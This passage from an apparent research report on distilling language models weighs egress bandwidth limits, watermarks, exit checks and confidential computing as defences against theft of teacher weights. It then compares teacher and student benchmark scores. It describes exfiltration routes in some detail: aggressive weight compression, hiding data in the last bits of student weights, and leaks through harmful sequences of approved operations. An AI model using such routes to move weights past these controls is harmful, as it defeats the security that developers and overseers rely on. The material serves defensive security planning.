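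Another difficulty with using this type of watermark on an internal store is that the company's own student would learn it too. If the company then released the student, a competitor who distilled it through the public service might pick up traces of the watermark, and the company would have trouble telling this from theft of the store. The watermark also does not protect saved probabilities unless the company distorts those as well. However, the company does not need a watermark to trace a stolen file of full probabilities that it recovers. Finlayson and colleagues showed that a single full output is enough to identify the model that produced it.

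Invented facts may suit an internal store better. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, added passages about a made-up entity to training data and found that models memorised the details. Longer, denser and more varied passages worked better. The watermark is meant to survive data filtering and later training, and the owner can check for it by questioning the suspect model, without seeing its weights.

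The company would know which passages are false and could leave them out when training its own student, so the released model would not spread them. It could also put different invented facts in each copy of the store, then use a suspect model's answers to identify the copy that leaked. The passages would have to resemble material that a thief is likely to keep. In a store of coding data, for instance, they could describe a software library that does not exist.

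## Can a company limit what leaves the teacher's servers and still distill at scale?

An egress limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the teacher's weights in a given time. It relies on the weights being large. An attacker who has broken into a company can send out a stolen password or a folder of emails within seconds, but needs a long time to send a terabyte through a slow connection. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack.

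The limit applies only to outgoing data, so the company can still send the teacher as many prompts and documents as it likes. Distillation is hard to reconcile with the limit because its purpose is to get information out of the teacher in bulk.

### What companies and researchers have published

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic, or egress, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold model weights, and calls them more experimental than the rest of the company's security programme. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even an attacker with deep access to its systems would struggle to copy a model out unnoticed. The report gives no figures for the limits. Setting them had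 the side benefit of making Anthropic find out where its data was going. Anthropic designed the wider set of measures to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, and left targeted state operations out of scope.

A company could go further and cut the machines off from outside networks altogether. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted this was feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic (2026) had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slows work, and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Inference means using a trained model, so the plan would cover a teacher that answers prompts but not the training of a student. The prototypes also lacked the physical security that a real isolated network would need.

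In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues apply their physical cap to "weight enclaves", the isolated groups of machines that hold the weights. Anything too large for the capped connection has to leave on encrypted drives. They don't settle how low the cap should be, but they advise companies to put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or to process the teacher's outputs there and send out less.

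Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gives a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply stop every theft short of a physical break-in, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. This optimism rests on an estimate that a developer's best model will not generate vastly more tokens in its lifetime than it has weights, but distillation alone can make it generate that many.

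### How much data distillation sends out

Suppose the teacher has one trillion weights at one byte each, so it takes up one terabyte, twice the size of the four-bit version assumed earlier. Suppose also that the egress limit is one terabyte a year, or about 32 kilobytes per second. The table shows how long different kinds of training data would take to leave the servers at that rate. All quantities are round numbers chosen for illustration.

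| What leaves | Bytes per token | Total size | Time at 1 terabyte a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logits for 10 trillion tokens of text | 256,000 (128,000 values of 2 bytes) | 2.56 exabytes | 2.6 million years |
| 256 probabilities per token for the same text | 1,536 (256 entries of 6 bytes) | 15 petabytes | 15,000 years |
| About 12 sampled tokens per position for the same text | 36 | 360 terabytes | 360 years |
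| One trillion tokens written by the teacher | 4 | 4 terabytes | 4 years |
| 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens | 4 | 16 gigabytes | 6 days |

A petabyte is 1,000 terabytes, and an exabyte is a million terabytes. The first three rows show the kind of data a company needs for distillation during pretraining, which Google does for its smaller Gemini models. Raising the limit would not help, because a connection fast enough to send out the 15 petabytes within a month could send out the whole teacher in under three minutes.

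The reasoning dataset in the last row, however, can leave the teacher's servers in less than a week, and the Thinking Machines experiments showed that a dataset of this size can be very useful.

### Compression helps both sides

If a company limits outgoing data to one terabyte a year, a thief can still take a one-terabyte model in less than a year by compressing the weights first. Developers who compress models to run them cheaply need the result to work immediately, but a thief can compress the weights much further and recover the lost accuracy later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it briefly on a billion tokens. Its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent.

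If S is the compressed size of the weights, C the egress limit and f the share of the outgoing traffic that the thief can use, the theft takes

T = S / (C · f)

At 1.15 bits per weight, the assumed teacher shrinks to 144 gigabytes, which a thief who controls all the traffic (f = 1) could send out in 52 days. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models might compress to 0.1 bits per weight, which would make the teacher 12.5 gigabytes, smaller than the reasoning dataset. They base this on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals. They did not show that a model recovered from the compressed weights would work well. The company should still base its limit on the teacher's compressed size, not its size on disk.

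In practice, f should be well below 1, because the thief has to hide the stolen data in outputs that look normal. Redwood Research argues that customers would notice strange or low-quality answers. That protection is weaker in distillation, since nobody reads most of the training data. Methods for verifying inference outputs, such as those in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), can narrow this hidden channel but not close it.

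Arithmetic coding can compress text too, using a copy of the same small language model on each side of the boundary. The small model predicts each token of the teacher's text, and the sender transmits only the information the receiver needs to correct the prediction. Tokens to which the small model assigns a high probability take almost no bits. An uncompressed token takes about 17 bits, and Rinberg and colleagues got chatbot text down to about a tenth of that by adapting the small model to each topic.

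At 1.7 bits per token, the 800,000 answers shrink from 16 gigabytes to 0.85. The company could then cut the limit to 10 gigabytes a year, which is 1 per cent of the teacher's size and in line with RAND's figure for servers where researchers may run any code. At that rate, the dataset would take about a month to leave, while the teacher compressed to 144 gigabytes would take 14 years and even the speculative 12.5-gigabyte version would take 15 months. A small reasoning dataset therefore fits under a limit that still protects the weights. A trillion tokens of teacher text would not fit, because even compressed they take up about 210 gigabytes, more than the compressed teacher.

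The company must be able to tolerate the theft of the small model, because a copy sits outside the boundary. Redwood Research suggests training it to imitate the teacher, which an earlier student would already have been trained to do. The copies inside and outside the boundary must also compute exactly the same probabilities. A small numerical difference between machines can corrupt all the text decoded after it, so the company should check that the text decodes correctly before deleting the original.

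### Scores for the student's own text

On-policy distillation suits an egress limit well because the student writes the text and the teacher returns only scores. In the earlier example, a training step has 256 answers of 8,000 tokens each. With one two-byte score per token, the scores total 4 megabytes, which would take about two minutes to send under a limit of one terabyte a year. That fits within the five minutes assumed for a step. If the teacher returned scores for 17 tokens at each position, sending them would take 37 minutes, and the student would spend most of its time waiting.

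At 10 gigabytes a year, sending even the single scores would take more than three and a half hours per training step. The company could avoid the wait by having the teacher score all the student's answers once, before training, as Zhao, Fu and colleagues did. The scores for 77,000 answers of 5,000 tokens come to about 0.8 gigabytes, which could leave the servers in about a month. The service should round the scores as coarsely as training allows, because a thief could hide data in the last digits of a number far more easily than in readable text.

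A teacher that only judged whether each answer was right would send out even less data. A million such verdicts, at one bit each, fill 125 kilobytes. Rinberg and colleagues tested a related idea. They had a small Claude model ask a larger one ten yes-or-no questions about the small model's solution, then revise it. On problems that the larger model could solve and the smaller could not, this fixed between 7 and 72 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark. However, on several benchmarks the small model did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. They also did not train the small model, so the experiment shows little about how much a student could learn from such sparse feedback.

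### When a tight limit is realistic

One terabyte a year is enough for about 250 billion uncompressed tokens. A teacher that only makes training data needs no more than that, but a model with paying customers needs far more. At the 2,000 tokens per exchange assumed earlier, the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba over three months would have exceeded the yearly limit. If a company also serves the teacher to the public, the servers it uses for that need a much higher limit, and a thief will try to copy the weights from those servers rather than from the well-guarded machines used for distillation. A tight limit is therefore most useful for an unreleased teacher, but it does not protect that teacher's outputs once they have left the servers.

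### Three places to train the student

The simplest design is to let text out through an interface that caps the volume and train the student on ordinary machines. The company can use less of the cap by selecting answers on the teacher's servers. If the teacher writes eight answers to each prompt and a grading program keeps the best, only an eighth of the text has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave the servers. That works for most uses but not for distillation, because the student needs to learn the reasoning.

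A company that wants its students to learn from the teacher's probabilities could send them to a second guarded zone, where the student's team works. Redwood Research proposes a similar arrangement, with an intermediate data centre for approved researchers and limits on what can leave it. Moving the 15 petabytes of sparse logits in a month requires a connection of about 6 gigabytes per second between the teacher and the zone. At that speed, a thief who controlled the teacher's machines could copy all of the teacher's weights into the zone in less than three minutes, so the limit that protects the weights has to be on what leaves the zone. The zone also needs almost as much physical protection as the teacher's machines. This arrangement lets the student's team run its own code without giving it any normal way to read the weights.

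The draft SL5 standard would not allow such a fast connection out of a weight enclave. The teacher's probabilities would have to leave on about 500 encrypted drives of 30 terabytes each. Each drive could hold 30 copies of the teacher's weights, so someone would have to check what was on them.

In the remaining design, the company trains the student inside the protected boundary, and only the finished student leaves. The output store stays inside, and the company can use any distillation method, including the few that need more than the teacher's outputs. A student with 20 billion weights at one byte each takes up 20 gigabytes. Sending it out would take about a week under a limit of one terabyte a year but two years under a limit of 10 gigabytes a year, so under the tighter limit the company would have to move it out on a drive.

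| | Text through a capped interface | Probabilities to a second guarded zone | Training inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of the teacher | Low if the limit is tight | Depends on the zone's exit and on the service that returns probabilities | Low with approved programs only, high if researchers can run their own code |
| Exposure of the output store | High, since it sits on ordinary machines | Moderate, since the student's team can read it | Low, since it never leaves |
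| Quality of the student | Good for reasoning and other skills learned late in training | Good, including distillation during pretraining | Best, since any method is possible |
| Compute | Cheapest, with little guarded hardware | Guarded hardware for the student as well, plus a fast connection and large storage | Guarded hardware for everything, possibly in one building |
| Debugging | Easy for the student, slow for anything that needs the teacher | Fairly easy, since researchers can inspect the data | Hard, since researchers see only approved measurements |

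The capped interface is probably the best choice for improving an existing student's reasoning, provided the company guards the exported text as carefully as the teacher's status requires. Distillation during pretraining needs one of the other two designs. The second zone makes sense while researchers are changing the method every week. Once the method is stable, training inside the boundary gives better protection for roughly the same hardware.

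That hardware may still be a serious constraint. Even a small student can take thousands of chips to train, as one of the Gemma 2 models did, and under this design all of those chips would need the same level of protection as the teacher. The draft SL5 standard also confines each weight enclave to one building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. A training run spread over several data centres, like Google's for Gemini 2.5, would need a very different method. One idea in the draft, which Thiergart and colleagues call speculative, is to carry updates between buildings on drives once a day.

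### Getting only the student out

Training the student inside the boundary creates a new risk, because the company then regularly sends out the student's weights, a large file of numbers that nobody can read, and the teacher is the same kind of file. No AI company appears to have published a procedure for telling the two apart before a file leaves, but a company could build one largely from controls that Anthropic and Thiergart et al. describe.

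The process would start with a written request that names the teacher, the training text, the student's architecture and size, the length of the run and the one file that should come out. Two people would approve it, at least one of them from outside the student's team. Anthropic already handles requests for access to weights in a similar way. The employee logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person authorises the request, and the permission is temporary. The draft SL5 standard would also require at least one of the two people to belong to the company's most thoroughly vetted group.

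The approved job should then run only a fixed program that the security team has tested and cryptographically signed. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside the enclave, so an engineer cannot log in and experiment. Researchers will still need to adjust settings such as the learning rate, which the program can accept as numbers within approved ranges. It should not accept a setting that loads a new loss function from a file, because that would introduce new code. The company also needs to screen outside training text before it enters, because an attacker could plant material in it that corrupts the student or tampers with the teacher's answers.

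Different people should write the program, sign it, start the job and release the result, so that an attacker who takes over one account cannot complete the theft. This will annoy small teams in which the same few engineers normally do everything, and they will be tempted to share credentials. The company has to provide enough staff for each role, or the same people will still control several steps.

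While the job runs, the software should log what it does on a separate system that the student's team cannot edit. For each run, the log should include hashes of the program, the settings, the training data, the teacher and the student at regular intervals. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. Similar signatures could record which teacher generated each training example.

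Researchers also need measurements of how training is going, and these count as outgoing data. Sending 1,000 four-byte numbers every minute adds up to 2.1 gigabytes a year, a fifth of the tighter limit. Error messages are more dangerous than numbers because a program can put anything in them. The company could let out only standard error codes and have cleared staff investigate the rest inside.

When training ends, a separate machine inside the boundary should check the outgoing file:

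1. Size. The approved architecture determines almost exactly how large the file should be. A 20-gigabyte student cannot conceal the one-terabyte teacher or even the 144-gigabyte compressed version. However, a thief could split the compressed version over eight files of the right size, so the company also has to limit the number of releases.
2. Architecture. The names, dimensions and number formats of the student's weight tables must match the request. The file should contain no comments, padding or extra fields where someone could put other data.
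3. Hash. The file's hash must match the one that the training program logged when it saved the finished student. This shows that nobody swapped the file afterwards, but not that the program saved an honest student in the first place.
4. Training record. The checker loads the student as it was at some logged point, reruns the signed program for perhaps a hundred steps and compares the result with the next saved version. It repeats this for several randomly chosen parts of the run, including the last.

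The checker should also give the student some ordinary tests, since a file of disguised data would produce nonsense. A thief could still hide a smaller amount of data in a student that works. Rerunning a calculation on different hardware can give slightly different numbers, so the checker may have to tolerate small discrepancies in the weights. If a thief could control the last bit of each weight, a student with 20 billion weights would carry 2.5 gigabytes of hidden data. Smuggling out the 144-gigabyte teacher this way would take 58 such students, but a few encryption keys would fit easily in one.

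The company could destroy most data hidden this way by randomly rounding the weights as they leave. Developers usually reduce a student's precision before release, and the exit machine could do this step. It would then log the new file's hash and pass the file to a second person for release.

The company needs separate rules for pruned students, because a pruned student consists partly of the teacher's weights but would still pass all four checks. Even a student that leaves the servers legitimately may have learned a great deal from the teacher, so the exit check does not determine how well the company should guard it afterwards.

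### What confidential computing can add

All these designs depend on the teacher's machines running the right software. Confidential computing lets the company verify this without trusting the machines' administrators. When an AI chip that supports it starts up, the chip computes hashes of its firmware and software and signs them with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A separate service sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the hashes match an approved list. The weights stay encrypted outside the chip's protected area, so an administrator who copies the host computer's memory can't read them. The same mechanism could also protect the output store and the student during training.

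Today's chips do not fully deliver this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Under the draft standard, AI chips would control their own memory, encrypt the traffic between them and resist tampering. These features take years to develop, and a company that wants them has to persuade the manufacturer while the chip is still being designed.

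An attacker may also be able to leak weights by combining approved operations in a harmful order. For example, one operation might copy part of a weight table into working memory and another might send working memory out as an answer, though each has a legitimate use. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, addresses this by having the chip's firmware check the sequence of operations. A company could also merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination.

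Such checks are easier for a teacher service, which repeats one calculation and rarely changes, than for training, which involves many more operations. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether they are feasible for training. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a feasibility study of confidential computing for all model research and development among the company's candidate projects from February. The two projects Anthropic had under way by April were a prototype of an isolated environment and a method for verifying outputs.

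Confidential computing also does not limit how much data leaves. If the approved program has a bug that writes weights into its answers, the chip will still run it and the key service will still release the keys. A company that distills with today's hardware can use confidential computing to keep administrators and intruders away from the teacher's weights, but it also needs a physical limit on the connection in case the approved software fails.

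## How much of the teacher's capability does the student inherit?

A good student can have a twentieth of its teacher's weights and still keep about 90% of its teacher's score on the kinds of problems it was trained on. It usually keeps less on other problems, and how much less depends on its size, the range of its training data and the model it started from. The most detailed evidence comes from Chinese developers, who publish scores for teachers and students on the same tests.

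### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used the model to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The students learned from text alone, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

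The table shows percentages of correct answers. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. In the majority column, each model tried every AIME problem 64 times and was scored on its most common answer.

| Model | Weights | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8 | 86.7 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
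| Llama student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Llama student | 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student reached 91 per cent of R1's AIME score with about a twentieth of the weights. Most of that skill probably came from the teacher, since Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size without reasoning training, scored 18.8. The starting model mattered as well as size, since the 70-billion-weight Llama student scored slightly lower on AIME than a Qwen student less than half as large.

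A student can close much of the remaining gap by attempting each problem many times. With 64 attempts per problem, the 7-billion-weight student did better than R1 did with one. If their answers are equally long, the student's 64 attempts take about 12 times as much arithmetic as R1's single attempt, but its weights fit on far cheaper hardware. Someone who steals a small student could use the same method. It works best for problems with short final answers that software can compare, and much less well for writing a report or running a long project.

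DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. It trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The resulting model scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, against 72.6 and 57.2 for the distilled student of the same size. In earlier trials, reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights had brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning DeepSeek used to train the teacher, R1. But once a company has a strong teacher, distilling its reasoning into small models takes much less computation than training each one by reinforcement learning.

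### Qwen3 and the cost of a good student

Alibaba's Qwen team measured that saving for the next generation of its models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team distilled six small models from two large ones, with 235 billion and 32 billion weights. The students first trained on the teachers' answers, then wrote their own answers and learned to match a teacher's logits on them.

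In one experiment, after the first stage, the team continued training an 8-billion-parameter student in two ways, using only math and programming questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not given |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

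Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU time. The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve, whereas reinforcement learning only made the student more reliable. Its evidence is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries, which rose from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent on AIME 2024 after distillation and did not change after reinforcement learning. AIME has 30 problems a year, so that rise is one problem. The 2025 result also improved by one problem, so the support for the broader claim is thin.

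The next table shows how the finished models' performance falls as they get smaller. BFCL tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, and INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages.

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | BFCL | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion (teacher) | 81.5 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.8 | 78.7 |
| 32 billion (teacher) | 72.9 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
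| 14 billion | 70.4 | 64.0 | 63.5 | 70.4 | 71.7 |
| 8 billion | 67.3 | 62.0 | 57.5 | 68.1 | 67.8 |
| 4 billion | 65.6 | 55.9 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 61.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 36.8 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 56.6 | 51.8 |
| 0.6 billion | 15.1 | 27.9 | 12.3 | 46.4 | 35.9 |

Scores decline slowly as the students shrink to 4 billion weights, then drop sharply below that size. The 4-billion-weight student has about a sixtieth of the larger teacher's weights and four-fifths of its AIME 2025 score, which means it gets nearly twice as many problems wrong. The difference barely shows on MATH-500, an easier test, where the student scores 97.0 and the teacher 98.0. Not all of the student's ability came from the teachers, because the Qwen3 models had extensive pretraining before distillation began.

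### Newer pairs

Many of the teacher-student pairs in 2026 research are small. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses a Qwen3 teacher with 30 billion weights and students with 1.7 and 4 billion, and *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) includes a pair from Google's Gemma 4 family with a 31-billion-weight teacher. These experiments are useful for comparing methods, but they provide little direct evidence about students of the largest commercial models.

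*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tests a new variant of on-policy distillation with an 8-billion-weight teacher that had already been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. A student with 1.7 billion weights rose from 10.0 to above 41 per cent on AIME 2024 within 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning alone brought the student to about 25 per cent in the same number of updates, and to 35 per cent after 240. The low starting score makes the gain look larger than it is, since the Qwen team's own 1.7-billion-weight model scores 48.3 per cent when it reasons at length.

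The second experiment used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A student with 0.6 billion weights ended up solving more of them than its 8-billion-weight teacher, which solved 64.5 per cent. A company therefore can't treat the teacher's score as a ceiling for the student, at least on a narrow task. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, performance collapsed partway through training and never caught up with the teacher's.

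### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The most systematic study of what determines a student's quality comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. Working mostly at Apple, they trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss on new text, to within about 1 per cent:

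Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) · [1 + (Lₜ / (d₁U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Lₛ is the student's loss, Lₜ is the teacher's loss, N is the number of weights in the student (excluding those that represent the vocabulary), and D is the number of tokens the student trains on. U is the loss the student would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

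In the formula, the student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a term for how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a student with unlimited size and data would match the teacher. The factor Lₜ^(−c₀) grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher makes finer distinctions that are harder to copy. The middle bracket adjusts for which of the two models is the stronger learner.

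A simplified example shows why a stronger teacher can do harm. It omits the middle bracket, sets c₀ to 2, and sets the last bracket, including its exponent, to 4.6 for a student with a small training budget and 2.3 for one with a large budget. These values are invented.

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss, small budget | Student's loss, large budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.24 | 2.87 |
| 2.1 | 3.14 | 2.62 |
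| 1.8 | 3.22 | 2.51 |

A student does best with the mid-strength teacher when the training budget is small, but can make use of the strongest one when the budget is large. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) looked for a rule that predicts the best teacher size from the student's size alone. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher trained for longer can be as useful as a large one trained for less time.

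They also found that distillation beats ordinary pretraining if the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. With enough text and computing power, ordinary training always catches up. A company that has no teacher and needs only one small model would do better to train it directly.

AI companies usually have a teacher, so distillation makes sense for them. But the teacher need not be their best model. When the researchers counted the compute used to both train and run the teacher, the most compute-efficient teacher was only slightly larger than the student. A company could sometimes use a medium-sized model for pretraining distillation instead of its most valuable one. This would be a simple way to reduce the number of places that hold the most valuable model's weights.

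This result may not carry over to reasoning. The formula predicts loss on web text, not the ability to solve hard problems. As Song and Zheng point out, it also assumes a fixed collection of text, whereas in on-policy distillation the text changes as the student learns. There are hints of a similar effect. In the Thinking Machines run, for example, a teacher with 8 billion weights worked slightly better than one with 32 billion. But R1 was more than 400 times the size of its smallest student and still taught it a good deal of mathematics.

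### Style or ability?

Three years ago, many researchers doubted that distillation from text could transfer much real ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

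On tests with known answers, however, the students did no better than their starting models at factual questions, programming or a general knowledge exam, and sometimes got worse with more training. They had learned to write like ChatGPT. For example, when asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, one student wrote a confident overview and a neat list of differences, but almost all of it was wrong. Using a larger starting model helped far more than training on more ChatGPT text.

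The same study also had a more hopeful result that people tend to forget. Broad imitation on a small dataset did not work, but a student trained only on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers about Wikipedia topics became much more accurate on such questions, approaching ChatGPT's accuracy.

Style can't explain the scores of R1's students, because an AIME answer is a number that is either right or wrong. By then, the starting models were much better, the teacher's text included its reasoning as well as its answers, and there was more of that text. At the 5,000 tokens per answer assumed earlier, 800,000 examples come to 4 billion tokens, about 27 times the largest dataset of 2023. DeepSeek changed all of these at once, so we can't tell from its results which mattered most.

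The older concern remains, however. If a student learns mainly what its training data covers, it should do worse than its teacher when the problems change. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* includes two such tests of R1's students, one on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, and one on the 2024 AIME translated into 55 languages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 in 55 languages |
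|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| R1's 70-billion-weight Llama student | 70.0 | 56.3 | 29.3 |
| R1's 32-billion-weight Qwen student | 72.6 | 49.6 | 44.6 |
| R1's 14-billion-weight Qwen student | 69.7 | 44.5 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion (distilled) | 79.3 | 70.4 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion (distilled) | 73.8 | 65.6 | 60.7 |

On the new contest, R1 lost about 10 points and its 32-billion-weight student lost 23. The translated problems are more revealing because the mathematics is identical. R1 lost 6 points on them and the student lost 28. A developer who looked only at the first column would wrongly conclude that the student had inherited nearly all of R1's capability.

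The two Qwen3 students held up much better, and the larger one matched R1 in all three columns. So a small model can have robust reasoning skills. The Qwen team used on-policy distillation and pretrained its models on text in 119 languages, and either could explain the difference. The 2025 column is weaker evidence for Qwen3 than for R1, because Alibaba released Qwen3 after the contest and its training text could have included the problems.

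### Facts and long tasks

Factual recall depends more on a model's size than reasoning does. A model can work out the answer to an algebra problem, but it has to have stored the name of a minor official or look it up. Learning to reason improved R1's factual recall only a little. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1 per cent against 24.9 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the same two models scored 79.8 and 39.2 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the students only on mathematics, science and programming, so it doesn't measure how many facts they kept.

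On INCLUDE, the Qwen3 student with 4 billion weights scored 17 points below the larger teacher, and the one with 0.6 billion weights scored 43 points below. A student with access to a search engine would lose less.

These reports contain less evidence on long tasks, in which a model works for hours with software tools. BFCL is the nearest test, and students do well on it. The 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model scores about the same as both its teachers, and R1's 32-billion-weight student is about 3 points behind R1. But BFCL mostly involves short exchanges, and a small difference in reliability at each step can become a large one over a long job. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time and a student 99 per cent, and that one mistake ruins the job. The teacher would complete 95 per cent of 10-step jobs and the student 90 per cent, but for 100-step jobs the figures would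 fall to 61 and 37 per cent.

Small models also handle long inputs less well than large ones. On RULER, which tests how well a model uses information in long texts, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 student scored 2 points below the larger teacher at 4,000 tokens and 19 points below it at 128,000. An agent that works for hours builds up a record of that length, so scores on short problems probably overstate how well a student can replace its teacher on long tasks.

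### Large and small siblings in late 2026

Companies' cheaper models can now perform almost as well as their more expensive ones. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 57 on the testing company's combined index. That matched GPT-6 Astra, the previous version of OpenAI's top model, at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. The new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher. On a test of planning and acting in the physical world, Astra scored 79 and Sol 78.

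There is no large gap between these two models on long programming tasks either. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) relays OpenAI's figure that Sol came within half a point of Astra on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, at a fifth of the cost. But on a test of answering questions about a codebase, Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, because it more often left out key facts.

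The gap in scores is wider in other model families. On the same index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36. In July, on an older version of the index, OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models scored 59, 55 and 51, and the last cost about 80 per cent less per task than the first (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

None of this measures distillation unless the cheaper model is a student. DeepSeek has documented that R1's six offshoots are students, and Alibaba has done the same for its small Qwen3 models. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-stage process for Alibaba's small models that also read images. Google has confirmed that it distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash and several Gemma models, and an Apple executive has confirmed distillation for four of Apple's models. No public source appears to document it for GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Haiku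 5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls Sol an "efficient, versatile model for everyday work", which could describe a distilled model or one made another way.

A model's price does not reliably show its size, because cost per task also depends on how many tokens the model writes, how efficiently the company runs it and how much profit the company wants. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, 31 per cent less than GPT-6 Sol, which it replaced after a week, although OpenAI charged the same per token apart from a larger discount on repeated input.

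## Do dangerous capabilities and safety training pass to the student?

A small model that nearly matches a large one on general tests may be far behind it at cyberattacks, or almost level with it on virology. AI companies therefore test new models separately for their ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports released with each model.

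These reports do not document that the small commercial models were distilled from larger ones. Anthropic (2026) lists text written by other models among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5, but it lists the same for the more capable Opus 5.5. Comparing large and small models from the same family still shows how much dangerous capability the smaller one keeps, whether or not it was distilled.

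### Small models on biology and cyber tests

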